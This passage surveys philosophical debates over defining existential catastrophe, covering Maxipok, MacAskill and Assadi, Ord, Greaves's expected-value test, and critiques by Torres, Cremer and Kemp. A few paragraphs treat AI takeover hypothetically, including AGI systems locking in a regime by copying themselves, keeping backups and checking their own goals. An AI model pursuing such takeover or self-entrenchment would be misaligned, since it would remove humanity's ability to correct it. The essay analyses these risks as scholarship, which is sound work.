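MacAskill and Assadi use a case called Strong World Government to show why the separation matters. In this case, small terrorist groups could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone on Earth. If the world's governments form a strong world government, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century falls from 1% to 0%. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at every future time.

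If a future in which humanity survives without the world government is worth 1, then P_b is 0.99, K_b is 1, P_x is 1 and K_x is 0.95.

| | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existential impact | (1 − 0.99) × 1 | +0.01 |
| Trajectory impact | 1 × (0.95 − 1) | −0.05 |
| Total | 0.95 − 0.99 | −0.04 |

Maxipok implies choosing the world government, because that maximises the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. But on these figures it is the worse option, since it would be worth having only if it reduced extinction risk by more than five percentage points. Broadening the definition of existential catastrophe doesn't fix this, because a future that keeps 95% of its value has not lost most of it.

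The result depends on the loss being certain and moderate. Suppose the world government instead had a 5% chance of becoming a totally worthless dictatorship and otherwise did no harm. The expected value of forming it is still 0.95, and the total impact is still −0.04. But now P_x is 0.95 and K_x is 1, so the entire loss is existential impact, and Maxipok gives the right answer. Whether someone thinks Maxipok handles such choices well will therefore depend on whether they expect authoritarian institutions to either fade away or become total, rather than settle at a level that makes life permanently somewhat worse.

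A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper on the EA Forum, objected that a counterexample does not refute a rule of thumb such as Maxipok, and that the right test is how often the rule gives good answers compared with other rules people might adopt. The paper argues against a more precise claim, that in the decisions with the highest long-term stakes, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best on existential impact. "Near-best" might mean achieving 90% of the greatest possible impact, and "close to near-best" 88%. The commenter doubted that people who had generally accepted Maxipok, including Bostrom, would have agreed to such a strong claim.

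### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill had already made a similar division in *Better Futures*, an essay series he released with the research organisation Forethought in August 2025. The first essay, *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), contrasts avoiding futures of roughly zero value, which the series calls "Surviving", with making good futures better, which it calls "Flourishing". The expected value of the future is approximately S × F, where S is the probability of surviving and F is the expected value of the future if we survive, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future.

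The division resembles the one in *What We Owe the Future* but classifies some cases differently. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (MacAskill 2025) counts as "not surviving" anything that locks humanity into a near-zero future in the near term, even if people remain alive. This includes a takeover by a worthless AI system, whether or not it kills anyone. It also includes a nearly worthless dictatorship, so preventing one counts as a contribution to survival rather than as a trajectory change, as it did in *What We Owe the Future*. In this respect *Better Futures* follows the broad definition of existential catastrophe, and it separates out only the improvements that the definition excludes.

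MacAskill argues that more value is at stake in flourishing than in survival. In his illustration, S is 80% and F is 10%, which makes the expected value of the future 0.08. Guaranteed survival would raise this to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large.

More generally, flourishing is the larger problem whenever F is smaller than S. MacAskill thinks F is smaller. He supports a high value for S with several risk estimates, including about 4% for extinction (from the forecasting site Metaculus), 1% for extinction (from a survey of superforecasters), and 16% for existential risk this century (from Ord). Only Ord's figure covers roughly what MacAskill means by not surviving, because the other two leave out worthless futures in which people remain alive. MacAskill accepts that the argument fails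 for anyone who thinks catastrophe is very likely.

Life could be good even if F is low. MacAskill compares today's rich countries with Cockaigne, the medieval myth of a land where food was unlimited and nobody grew old. A medieval peasant might think we already live there, though our societies are far from perfect. Similarly, a future that would seem utopian to us could still fall far short of what is possible.

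The factor of 36 compares the benefits of solving each problem completely, which nobody can do. The value of a smaller project depends on how much it raises S or F proportionally. Raising S from 80% to 81% multiplies expected value by 1.0125, and so does raising F from 10% to 10.125%. MacAskill says that if his case fails, it will probably be because people can't find good ways to raise F. He adds that work on AI safety and engineered pandemics also looked hopeless a decade earlier, and became tractable because people put effort into it.

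MacAskill argues that flourishing is more neglected because most people badly want not to die or lose all power, while few worry about whether people thousands of years from now will be making a subtle moral mistake. He concludes that high existential risk would require a major failure of rationality. Rohin Shah replied in the comments that such failures are normal for anything that requires foresight, so people's desire to survive is weaker protection than MacAskill suggests.

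Another commenter observed that raising S is good only if the future is good, whereas raising F is good either way. Forethought's *Better Futures* assumes that F is positive. MacAskill agreed with the commenter, but also with Ben West's reply that it is hard to find any particular project that would reliably make the future flourish. West's example was legal rights for digital minds, which might protect enormous numbers of beings from harm but might also leave humans so outnumbered that they lost all influence.

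### Ord's classification

Ord's framework partly supports the separation. Besides the gains, advancements and enhancements already described, he defines a "speed-up", in which progress is permanently faster by a factor γ, so that humanity might achieve in 100 years what would otherwise have taken 101. The table shows the value of each kind of change, where v₀ is the value of humanity per year today and v_τ is its value per year at the end.

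| Change | Value if the end date stays fixed | Value if the end comes earlier too |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advancement by a period δt | (v_τ − v₀) δt | −v₀ δt |
| Speed-up by a factor γ | (v_τ − v̄)(1 − 1/γ) τ | −v̄ (1 − 1/γ) τ |
| Gain of size δv | δv × τ | |
| Enhancement by a factor γ | (γ − 1) v̄ τ | |
| Multiplying the chance of survival by γ | (γ − 1) v̄ τ | |

(The figures for advancements and for speed-ups with a fixed end date are approximations for small changes. The last row treats the catastrophe as happening now and leaving nothing of value.)

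The last two formulas are identical. Ord concludes that anyone choosing between an enhancement and a reduction in existential risk should compare the factors. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% is as valuable as making every future moment 1.25% better. This supports Beckstead's claim that the size of the future doesn't by itself favour reducing existential risk, because a longer or better future increases the value of enhancements and risk reduction in the same proportion.

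Advancements do much worse. If humanity lasts a million years and spends most of them on a high plateau, bringing all progress forward by one year is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival. Ord thinks a small group could achieve that improvement in survival far more easily. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, he adds that advancing progress could be good or bad depending on whether it also brings forward the end of humanity, which we know very little about. He suggests either learning more about this or favouring some kinds of progress over others, "changing where we are going, rather than just how soon we get there".

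Ord's main doubt about enhancements is whether they would last. An improvement that somebody else would have made a century later is only a temporary benefit. Agriculture, for example, sped up human progress enormously, but people invented it independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever did it first probably only made it happen sooner. A true enhancement must be something that would never have happened otherwise. Reducing existential risk meets this condition more easily, because the definition of existential catastrophe already requires the loss to be irreversible, or nearly so. In the discussion of his post, Ord said that of the small changes he had considered, existential risk reduction excited him most, followed by enhancements.

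MacAskill thought the chapter gave enhancements too little credit. Future people might never make an improvement, simply because they don't want to. He imagined one society run by hedonists, who try to maximise pleasure, and another run by people who try to satisfy preferences. Even if the hedonists would produce more value, there is no reason to expect the others to switch. Only someone who thinks future people will both discover the moral truth and act on it can assume that the better values will eventually win.

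### What the broad view can reclaim

Ord replied to this example that he might count permanent control by the wrong moral system as an existential catastrophe, and this is the broad view's main answer to the separate-class position. Lock-in, where civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave, can explain why an improvement would never happen later. But if the locked-in loss is large enough, preventing it counts as existential risk reduction. A lasting change of another kind would have to be smaller or only partly locked in. Bostrom had replied to Beckstead in much the same way, saying that the notion of existential catastrophe already covers many trajectory changes.

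The reply works for large losses, but MacAskill's example may not involve one. In a footnote to his chapter, Ord suggests that an existential catastrophe could leave at most about a tenth of the future's value. A preference-satisfying society that produces 5% of what the hedonists would have produced falls below that limit, but one that produces 60% does not, even though the other 40% is permanently lost. Ord would have to raise his limit far above a tenth to call the second case an existential catastrophe.

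The broad view more plausibly covers some of the value in *Better Futures*. In MacAskill's illustration, surviving futures achieve on average 10% of the value that is feasible. Many of those futures could be what Bostrom calls flawed realisations, which he counts as existential catastrophes. If so, much of the gain that MacAskill credits to flourishing would come from reducing existential risk. These futures may not be catastrophes under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, because an outcome worth 10% is no loss of expected value if people already expected about 10%.

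A commenter on *Against Maxipok* defended a moderate form of the broad view's reply. They argued that most lock-ins that would predictably take humanity away from the best outcomes would leave less than 10% of the value otherwise available, and would therefore be existential catastrophes themselves. The commenter stressed the word "most", and accepted that dividing the universe equally between a civilisation that does good things with it and one that doesn't would be an exception.

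That exception shows that some lasting improvements do not reduce existential risk. Suppose that humanity has a 90% chance of survival, and that if it survives, half of all resources will go to people who use them as well as possible, while the other half will produce nothing of value. The expected value of the future is 0.45. Raising the well-used share from 50% to 51% adds 0.009 without making any catastrophe less likely, whereas raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.005. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that people could cause such a shift by slightly increasing the influence of better moral views before anyone divides up space.

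Many of their other proposals could have both kinds of impact. They want to keep any single country or company from dominating the institutions that govern artificial general intelligence, and to require governments to renew major treaties on digital rights and space periodically. Suppose that a treaty spreading control of advanced AI makes a permanent dictatorship less likely, raising the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 80% to 81%. Suppose that it also makes futures without a catastrophe 2% better, because more groups have a say in them. If those futures were worth 1 before the treaty, it has an existential impact of 0.01 and a trajectory impact of about 0.016. Counting only the existential impact would undervalue the treaty by more than half.

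## The view that extinction should be kept apart from everything else

The broad view and the separate-class view both treat extinction as one of several ways to lose the value of the future. People who hold the narrow view want extinction to have its own category, even if other outcomes would be just as bad. Some of them think extinction is easier to define than a loss of potential. Others want a category that people with very different values can share, and still others believe that only extinction has lasting effects. A person can accept any one of these reasons and reject the rest.

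### Defining extinction without a theory of value

Greaves begins with the simplest definition of existential catastrophe, which is the extinction of the human species. She singles out humans because far more value depends on their survival than on that of any other species. Humans have a greater capacity for wellbeing than most other animals. Their intelligence has also let them raise their numbers and living standards enormously, and it gives them alone a realistic chance of settling beyond Earth.

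But our successors could also be intelligent and sentient, so Greaves replaces "the human species" with intelligent and sentient life. She adds "premature" because an ending that nobody could have postponed is irrelevant to any decision. The definition specifies "Earth-originating" life because life "on Earth" would leave out people who had moved to other planets. If it covered life anywhere, our disappearance wouldn't count as extinction as long as a distant alien civilisation survived. The full definition is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

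Aliens might still affect how bad the loss would be. The forum post *Are existential risks just about humanity* points out that they could create value with resources that humanity would otherwise have used, though it argues that this should make little practical difference. With an extinction-based definition, people who disagree about how bad the loss would be can still agree on whether an extinction has occurred.

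Premature extinction is the only existing definition of existential catastrophe that Greaves considers purely descriptive. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to her that such a definition might have advantages. It might be useful in scientific settings that discourage open value judgements. A volcanologist can estimate the chance that an eruption would kill everyone without first deciding what makes a civilisation good.

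Greaves isn't convinced that this requires a descriptive definition. Researchers could use a value-laden concept to decide which events are worth studying, and then study each event in ordinary scientific terms. For example, they could ask how long an AI-enforced dictatorship would probably last without asking how bad it would be.

Greaves's main objection is that even the refined definition is too narrow, because it leaves out survivable catastrophes such as a permanent dictatorship. This is a good reason to add a broader category, but not to drop the narrower one, and Greaves herself calls extinction a useful concept.

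Her definition also depends on values. None of its terms is evaluative, but she chose "intelligent" and "sentient" because she thinks these properties make humans special. "Sentient" is also difficult to apply in practice, since it may be harder to establish whether a machine feels anything than whether a government is a tyranny.

### Whose idea of humanity's potential

A separate category for extinction also appeals to people who distrust the word "potential". Émile Torres, a philosopher and former visiting scholar at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, attacked the longtermist idea of potential in *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (Current Affairs, 2021). Longtermism is, broadly, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. According to Torres, the "potential" that longtermists want to protect involves subjugating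 nature, maximising economic productivity, replacing humanity with a "posthuman" species, colonising the universe, and creating a vast population inside computer simulations.

Torres is especially worried that this makes other disasters look less important. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded research on existential risk, told an interviewer that climate change would not be an existential risk without runaway warming. Torres traces the remark to Bostrom, who described a recoverable collapse of civilisation as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind".

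Torres objects to ranking disasters by their effect on the far future. Giving extinction its own category would not answer this objection, because people can rank disasters that way whichever definition they use. A category limited to extinction would still exclude warming that leaves survivors, and it would exclude some permanent damage that the broad definition would include.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue more directly for keeping extinction separate. Their paper *Democratising Risk* (2021) describes a "techno-utopian approach" that they think has dominated the field. It combines transhumanism, which sees value in people becoming something more than human; total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest possible sum of wellbeing; and a strong form of longtermism. On this approach, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it fails to reach technological maturity and stay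 there.

They give the example of humans living sustainably and equitably for the next billion years, but without major technological progress. The techno-utopian definition puts this future in the same category as near-term extinction in a nuclear war.

Their example fits Bostrom's 2013 classification, which includes permanent stagnation. Cremer and Kemp go further and say that the approach equates the two outcomes morally. That doesn't follow, because two outcomes can belong to one category without being equally bad. But Maxipok does treat them alike, since its only criterion is the probability of avoiding both.

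Cremer and Kemp argue that few people hold the beliefs behind this approach. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. They accept that an unusual view may be correct, but object to relying on it alone when the decisions affect everyone and nobody knows which moral theory is right.

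Defenders of the broad view can reply that "potential" no longer means this. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres describe a first wave of research with an explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian outlook, and a second that grew out of longtermism. Ord's definition doesn't mention technology. He treats humanity's potential as all the futures open to it, and proposes that humanity first reach safety and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what to aim for. Someone who thinks the billion-year sustainable society would be a fine future can use Ord's definition and deny that such a society is a catastrophe.

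People can also care about humanity's potential without being utilitarians. Ord discusses other reasons to care about existential risk, including the betrayal of our past and the virtues and vices of whole civilisations.

Some replies concern how Torres treats the people involved. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* objects that Torres quotes Bostrom's remark that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" without the qualifier that this holds for standard utilitarians. Torres uses the label "TESCREAL" for a group of ideas including transhumanism and longtermism. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* argues that Torres writes as if everyone who believes one of these ideas believes them all, although plenty of people worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism.

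These replies are less effective against Cremer and Kemp (2024), who anticipate the main one. In the book version of *Democratising Risk*, they concede that Ord's definition and the expected-value definition are neutral in theory, but doubt that people use them neutrally. *The Precipice* classes a permanent return to life without agriculture as a destruction of potential, and Cremer and Kemp find no explanation of why someone who mainly values virtue, freedom or equality should agree. In one respect they prefer Bostrom's openly transhumanist definition, because readers can more easily reject values they can see.

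They also think that Ord's plan is in the wrong order. Ord wants humanity to make itself safe before it decides what its potential is, but nobody can tell which risks threaten that potential without some idea of what it is. Keeping every option open doesn't solve the problem, because Ord wants to rule out dystopias, and people can't tell which futures are dystopian without deciding what is valuable. People with different values would also make different choices about how to reach safety. A transhumanist may see slower technological progress as a danger, while somebody else sees it as protection.

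This objection is strong for disputed futures but weak for the worst ones. People don't need to agree on the best society to agree that a permanent, brutal dictatorship would waste humanity's future. Cremer and Kemp come close to accepting this when they suggest that it may be easier to specify dystopias that most theories of value would reject than to develop a shared idea of humanity's potential. A broad category could include those dystopias alongside extinction, although it would probably leave out the sustainable society and perhaps the return to foraging.

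Cremer and Kemp propose that researchers study four subjects separately: the ethics of extinction, the ethics of different forms of society, the causes of global catastrophes, and the causes of human extinction. The causes suit scientific risk analysis, while the ethics is mostly philosophical. People who disagree about the ethics can then use the same risk estimates. For example, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whom Cremer and Kemp cite, thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future people from being born. She and Bostrom could accept the same estimate of extinction risk while disagreeing about why extinction matters.

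Extinction is a good shared category because most people want to avoid it. A descriptive definition alone would not make it one. Bostrom's criterion for permanent stagnation is also descriptive, but under it the billion-year sustainable society is a catastrophe.

There is also less agreement about what counts as extinction when humans have successors. Cremer and Kemp would study the existing species, *Homo sapiens*, partly because researchers can ask living people what future they want. If everyone's descendants gradually became a different species, that would count as extinction for Cremer and Kemp but not for Greaves. People who want to keep extinction separate still have to decide whether they mean the end of *Homo sapiens* or the end of both *Homo sapiens* and its successors.

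### If only extinction has permanent effects

The argument from persistence doesn't depend on any of this. A person can accept that a permanent dictatorship would be as bad as extinction but deny that any dictatorship would be permanent. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi use "persistence skepticism" for the view that the effects of everything except the extinction of human-originating civilisation eventually fade. On this view, extinction lasts because nobody remains to put things right, but regimes fall and values drift, so after long enough the world is no better or worse, on average, than it would have been anyway.

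Some invented numbers show why this view is attractive. Suppose that humanity could last a billion years and that a dictatorship has a 1% chance of collapsing each century. It would last 10,000 years on average, which is terrible for the people who live under it but only 0.001% of humanity's future. For the regime to have an even chance of lasting the full billion years, its chance of collapsing each century would have to be only about seven in a hundred million. Human history is far too short to contain evidence of an institution that stable.

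MacAskill and Assadi argue that this view supports a narrower rule than Maxipok, which they call Max-PS: maximise the probability that human-originating civilisation survives. The view may seem to support Maxipok because it leaves no room for smaller lasting improvements, but Maxipok also includes preventing permanent dystopias, which a persistence sceptic thinks can't happen. The sceptic could keep Maxipok's wording, because extinction would then be the only existential catastrophe left to avoid, but the list of things to work on would change.

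The biggest change concerns AI alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Ord gives it the highest priority in *The Precipice*. MacAskill and Assadi say Max-PS would not lead to work on alignment, because even if AI systems took over and killed every human, human-originating civilisation would continue in the form of the machines.

That conclusion depends on which machines count as survivors. If the machines felt nothing and created no beings that did, the takeover would count as an extinction under Greaves's definition, so a survival rule based on it would still include at least some alignment work. The sceptic must also believe that the machines' goals would drift until their civilisation was worth about as much, on average, as ours would have been, which is harder to believe about software than about a human dynasty.

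### Whether AI and space settlement could make things permanent

MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in is reasonably likely this century, and at least as likely as extinction. Their main reason is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. They draw on work by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman to argue that an AGI system could enforce a constitution indefinitely. It could make exact copies of itself, store backups in many places, and reload earlier versions to check that its goals had not changed. Human rulers could design the constitution, or AGI systems could set up their own government.

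This would remove an important cause of political change, since human rulers die and their successors often want something different. It would not remove rivals, and MacAskill and Assadi's example assumes a global hegemon that has none. Being able to make a constitution permanent also doesn't give anyone a reason to do so. The paper suggests that people who know that moral arguments would change their minds might bind themselves in advance, so that their resources still go to their original purpose. We can only guess whether many people would want this, and backup copies don't make it more likely.

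The other mechanism is the division of space. MacAskill and Assadi think it plausible that, with mature technology, a group that holds a star system could defend it against an attacker with far more resources. Targets are hard to hit across light years, and defenders could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy the resources the attacker wants. If they are right, the first group to claim each part of space might keep it forever.

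But secure borders don't stop the people inside them from changing their values. MacAskill and Assadi say that each group's values and system of government would be locked in along with its territory, which would require something inside the territory, such as AGI enforcement, to hold them fixed. Without that, two groups might keep their original star systems for a billion years while their values changed so much that it no longer mattered who had settled where. So unless the argument from AGI also works, the argument from space gives little support to the idea that values would be permanent.

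The AGI argument explains how a temporary regime could matter for the very long run. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a dictator who secures power for 10 years, uses that time to gain another 20, and reaches AGI before the 20 years are up. History is then a poor guide, because AGI was not available to past dictators.

These forecasts are speculative. MacAskill and Assadi give no calculation behind their claim that lock-in is at least as likely as extinction, and both mechanisms rest on technology that nobody has used in this way. But lock-in doesn't have to be likely to count against a survival-only rule. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the sceptics are right and the dictatorship lasts 10,000 years on average, and a 1% chance that lock-in works and it lasts a billion years. Its expected duration is about 10 million years, nearly all of it from the 1% chance. Someone who ignores everything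 except survival would have to be almost certain that lock-in is impossible, or that nobody can affect what gets locked in.

The doubt about influence is more reasonable. One commenter on *Some considerations for different ways to reduce x-risk*, an EA Forum essay, thought it unclear whether people can affect the long-term trajectory at all, except in concrete upcoming cases where values might get locked in. The kind of lock-in MacAskill and Assadi describe would be a reason to work on the rules for AGI and space. It would be a much weaker reason for a general campaign to improve people's values, because the campaign's effects might fade before any lock-in occurs.

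The benefit of preventing extinction may not last either. If humanity faces a 1% risk of extinction in every century, preventing an extinction today gains about 10,000 more years on average, the same as the average life of the dictatorship in the earlier example. It gains a billion years only if later generations reduce the risk to almost nothing and keep it there. Someone who doubts that trajectory changes last therefore has to expect safety from extinction to be very stable, while denying that any government or set of values could be equally stable.

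### Views on which extinction is not the worst outcome

Some people doubt that extinction would be so terrible, either because they think nobody is wronged by never being born or because they think suffering matters most. They have a different reason to keep extinction separate. Someone who gives strong priority to reducing suffering may think extinction would be less bad than the permanent dictatorship, and better than many futures that other people would call acceptable. They would have little use for a single figure that combined extinction with the dictatorship.

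*Some considerations for different ways to reduce x-risk* separates the risk that Earth-originating intelligent life dies out from "quality risk", the risk of a very large civilisation that isn't very good. If the future would be neutral or bad on balance, work against extinction looks less promising and may even be harmful. The author tentatively favours trying to extend moral concern to all sentient beings, which could improve the future if humanity survives. A commenter adds that a world government and better surveillance might make extinction less likely but make it more likely that a poor set of values becomes permanent.

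One can reach a similar conclusion without giving suffering any special priority. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi consider a theory on which goodness has an upper limit but badness does not. A world of a hundred billion free and happy people might already be close to the limit, so filling the galaxies with more of them would add almost nothing, whereas misery would be worse the further it spread. The accessible universe contains about 10²² star systems, so on this theory the worst future would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. If the chance of that worst future is more than about one in 10²², humanity's survival has negative expected value.

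MacAskill and Assadi present this as a problem for anyone who defends Maxipok by putting an upper limit on value, because such a theory might imply that we should promote extinction. Many people would rather reject a theory than let its conclusions depend on such a small probability. But someone who accepted the theory could agree with Bostrom's estimate of extinction risk and want that risk to increase.

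## Where the line falls under a broad definition

Someone who agrees that a permanent dictatorship can be an existential catastrophe still has to say how bad it must be to count as one, and compared with what. Bostrom and Ord leave much of this open. In a 2024 paper in *The Monist*, Greaves works through the possible answers. Fairly small differences between them can change whether a future counts as an existential catastrophe.

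### Judging by how things turn out

Under the simplest broad definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if, in hindsight, it caused the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that value as the amount that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. This includes the value of animals whose lives depend on what humanity does, but not the pleasures of aliens we never meet.

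On this definition, nobody can be sure at the time whether a catastrophe has happened. If a new dictatorship has a 1% chance of falling, there is about a 99% chance that the takeover is an existential catastrophe. The definition is still usable, because making such a takeover less likely still reduces existential risk.

Greaves is more worried about the events that the definition includes by accident. Suppose you help a stranger across the road. The delay changes who meets whom and which children they have, and a century later this leads to a permanent totalitarian takeover. Under the definition, helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe. This sounds odd, but Greaves doesn't think it does much harm, because refusing to help was just as likely to lead to disaster in some other unpredictable way. Nobody therefore has a reason to stop helping people across roads.

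One way to exclude the road-crossing is to count only the harm that is part of the event itself, as the deaths in the Boxing Day tsunami are part of the tsunami. But most of the loss from extinction or a permanent dictatorship comes long afterwards, so this rule would exclude the cases the definition is meant to cover. Another way is to count only losses that somebody could reasonably have predicted, but Greaves points out that this already comes close to a definition based on expected value.

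### The expected-value test

The definition that Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed in 2015 refers to the loss of "a large fraction of expected value". Greaves turns this into an inequality. An event C is an existential catastrophe if:

E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

V is the value of a complete possible history, and p gives the probability of each history, so E[V, p] is the expected value before taking C into account. p_C gives the probabilities supposing C happens. X is the immediate, painless extinction of humanity, and p_X gives the probabilities supposing X happens. α is the threshold, a fraction smaller than 1.

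The left side is the expected value that C destroys. The bracket on the right is the expected value that depends on humanity having a future at all. C counts as an existential catastrophe if it destroys more than the fraction α of the value in the bracket.

In the earlier case of a dictatorship with a small chance of escape, the takeover reduced expected value from 80.5 to 5.95, a loss of 74.55. Extinction was worth 0, so it would have lost all 80.5, and the takeover loses 92.6% as much. Greaves says that one might set the threshold α at 90%, but that 50% would also be reasonable. The takeover counts as an existential catastrophe at either level. She doesn't look for a more exact figure because she thinks the concept is vague and that a good definition should be vague in the same way.

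Because the test measures value relative to extinction, people don't have to agree on where zero lies. If wild animals would add 20 to the value of every history, including the one in which humanity dies out, both sides of the inequality stay the same. But the test requires humanity's survival to be good on balance. If survival had a lower expected value than extinction, the bracket would be negative, and even an event that changed nothing would pass, because 0 is greater than any negative number. Greaves avoids this by assuming that premature extinction would be enormously bad.

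### Why bad news is not a catastrophe

Cotton-Barratt and Ord specified objective probabilities so that discovering a comet would not itself be an existential catastrophe. Greaves looks for a more precise way to get the same result. She mainly uses evidential probabilities, which are the probabilities a person's evidence supports, whatever that person believes. A bad day or a tingle in the little finger might make somebody much more pessimistic about humanity's prospects without destroying anything.

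Comparing a person's evidential probabilities before and after an event isn't enough to tell whether it was an existential catastrophe. Extinction leaves nobody with any evidence, so the clearest existential catastrophe wouldn't count as one under this test. The test also fails when people don't know what has happened to them, as in a case Greaves calls "Secret lock-in".

In this case, a totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world and makes life grim for nearly everyone. People organise a resistance and reasonably hope to win within their lifetimes. Only the dictators' inner circle knows that the regime's AI technology makes it impossible to remove. Humanity might believe for the rest of its existence that it will soon be free. Greaves asks what would happen if people found out.

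Some invented numbers show the problem. Suppose that the resistance's evidence supports a 90% chance of victory. A future with victory is worth 80, and one without it is worth 5:

0.90 × 80 + 0.10 × 5 = 72.5

The resistance then obtains compelling evidence that nobody can remove the regime. If it updates its probabilities in the usual way, by conditioning on the evidence, expected value falls to 5. This is a loss of 93%, so the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe. It seems more natural to say that the catastrophe happened when the dictators took over, and that the discovery only revealed it.

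Greaves solves this with an operation called counterfactual imaging, in which we work out what would happen if people made the discovery, holding fixed everything that came before it. The discovery then doesn't change whether the regime is invincible. If the regime is vulnerable, the evidence people have found is misleading. The chance of victory therefore remains 90% and expected value 72.5, so the discovery is not a catastrophe.

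The same distinction matters in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A reliable predictor has already decided whether to put a fortune in a closed box, based on whether it expects you to take only that box or a second one too. Taking only the closed box is good evidence that the fortune is there, but doesn't cause it to be there. Under conditioning, that evidence is a reason to take only the closed box, while under imaging, only what your choice can cause matters.

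Under imaging, news can still be catastrophic if the news itself causes the harm. If the evidence were false and the resistance gave up because of it, the discovery would make humanity lose a struggle it could have won.

Greaves thinks it would be better to be able to say that the discovery is evidence of a catastrophe and not one itself, but she doesn't insist that calling it a catastrophe is a serious mistake. Someone who did so wouldn't waste resources trying to prevent the discovery, because there is plausibly no way to make bad news less likely without also making good news less likely.

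How people describe the takeover also matters. Suppose expected value was 80.5 beforehand. A takeover of unknown strength reduces it to 72.5, a loss of only 10%. A takeover by a regime that nobody can ever remove reduces it to 5, a loss of 94%. Only the takeover together with the lock-in passes the test, even though nobody outside the inner circle could have described it that way.

Evidential probabilities also cause difficulty with catastrophes that everyone already knows about. If a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and everyone has known this since, their probabilities in 2023 already take it into account. Supposing that it happened doesn't change those probabilities, so it seems not to count as a catastrophe. Greaves suggests using the probabilities from before the takeover. She compares the difficulty to an old problem about how known facts can support a new scientific theory, and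 expects a solution to one to work for the other.

Objective chances, if they exist, avoid both difficulties. The relevant chances are the kind people sensibly refer to when they say that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, even if physics is deterministic. President Kennedy similarly put the chance of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". These chances can't come from fundamental physics, because if physics is deterministic, the actual future always had a probability of 1 and no event ever changes that. On this version of the definition, an existential catastrophe occurs between two times if expected value, calculated from the chances, falls by a large enough fraction between them. The secret lock-in lowers the chance of recovery, and discovering it doesn't lower that chance any further.

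It is hard to decide which science the chances should come from, since psychology and chemistry describe the same events differently. Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities for this reason, but thinks a reasonable person could prefer chances.

### Three readings of "potential"

Most writers on existential risk define it in terms of lost potential rather than lost expected value. Greaves considers three possible meanings of "potential".

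One reading is the value of the best future that remains possible. Greaves rejects it because a catastrophe may leave that future possible, as with the dictatorship that people have a small chance of escaping.

Another reading of humanity's potential is the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best course of action open to it. Ord mentions this reading in an endnote to *The Precipice*. It has some appeal, since people often say that a talented person who never tries has wasted their potential, not lost it. Convergence Analysis likewise distinguishes an existential catastrophe from a future in which humanity keeps its potential but never uses it well. Greaves objects that many of the futures people worry about are bad because humanity doesn't act well in them. Nobody expects humanity to end up in a totalitarian dictatorship if it follows the best possible course, so this reading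 excludes cases the concept should include.

The remaining reading of "potential" is expected value, which weights the value of every possible future, good or bad, by its probability. Greaves concludes that "potential" ought to mean this. A definition in terms of potential is then equivalent to one in terms of expected value, and she thinks it is less confusing to say "expected value".

### Whether the loss must last

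The expected-value test doesn't require the damage to be permanent. Greaves uses a case called "Short-lived astronomical suffering" to show why someone might want that requirement. In the 21st century, a powerful sadist creates an enormous number of people whose lives consist entirely of torture. They outnumber all the people expected to live after 2200. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 everything returns to normal.

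A brief disaster with enough victims destroys as much expected value as extinction, so it counts as an existential catastrophe under a broad definition. Greaves thinks it may be useful to exclude such a disaster, and her preferred definition requires a "permanent" loss. Her practical reason is that nobody seriously expects a brief disaster on this scale, and in all the cases people do worry about, wellbeing is lower for the whole of humanity's future.

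The sadist's damage is permanent in the sense that nothing can ever restore the value lost since the 2020s. To exclude the case, Greaves needs a second sense of "permanent", in which the damage isn't permanent because the future from 2200 onwards is as promising as it would have been anyway.

Requiring permanence need not revive the old puzzle about regimes that people eventually escape, because permanence can also be a matter of expectation. When a dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling takes over, expected wellbeing goes down for every later century. Even if people later escape, it is still true that these expectations fell at the time of the takeover.

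Someone who cares only about the amount of value lost may still find the exclusion arbitrary, since the sadist's crime is by assumption as bad as extinction. Greaves accepts this kind of trade-off, in which extra conditions make a definition less general but more informative about the cases that matter in practice.

### How the verdict depends on the baseline

Greaves prefers to compare a loss with the expected value of the future. By contrast, Cotton-Barratt and Ord read Bostrom's definition as comparing the outcome with "the most optimistic potential we could reach". An invented example shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose that there are three possible futures. Extinction is worth 0 and has a probability of 20%. Poor survival is worth 10 and has a probability of 50%. The best future is worth 100 and has a probability of 30%. The expected value is:

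0.20 × 0 + 0.50 × 10 + 0.30 × 100 = 35

Suppose that some event locks in a future worth 10. Humanity no longer risks extinction, but it has lost its chance of the best future. Expected value falls from 35 to 10, a loss of 71%. The locked-in future is worth 90% less than the best future humanity could have reached.

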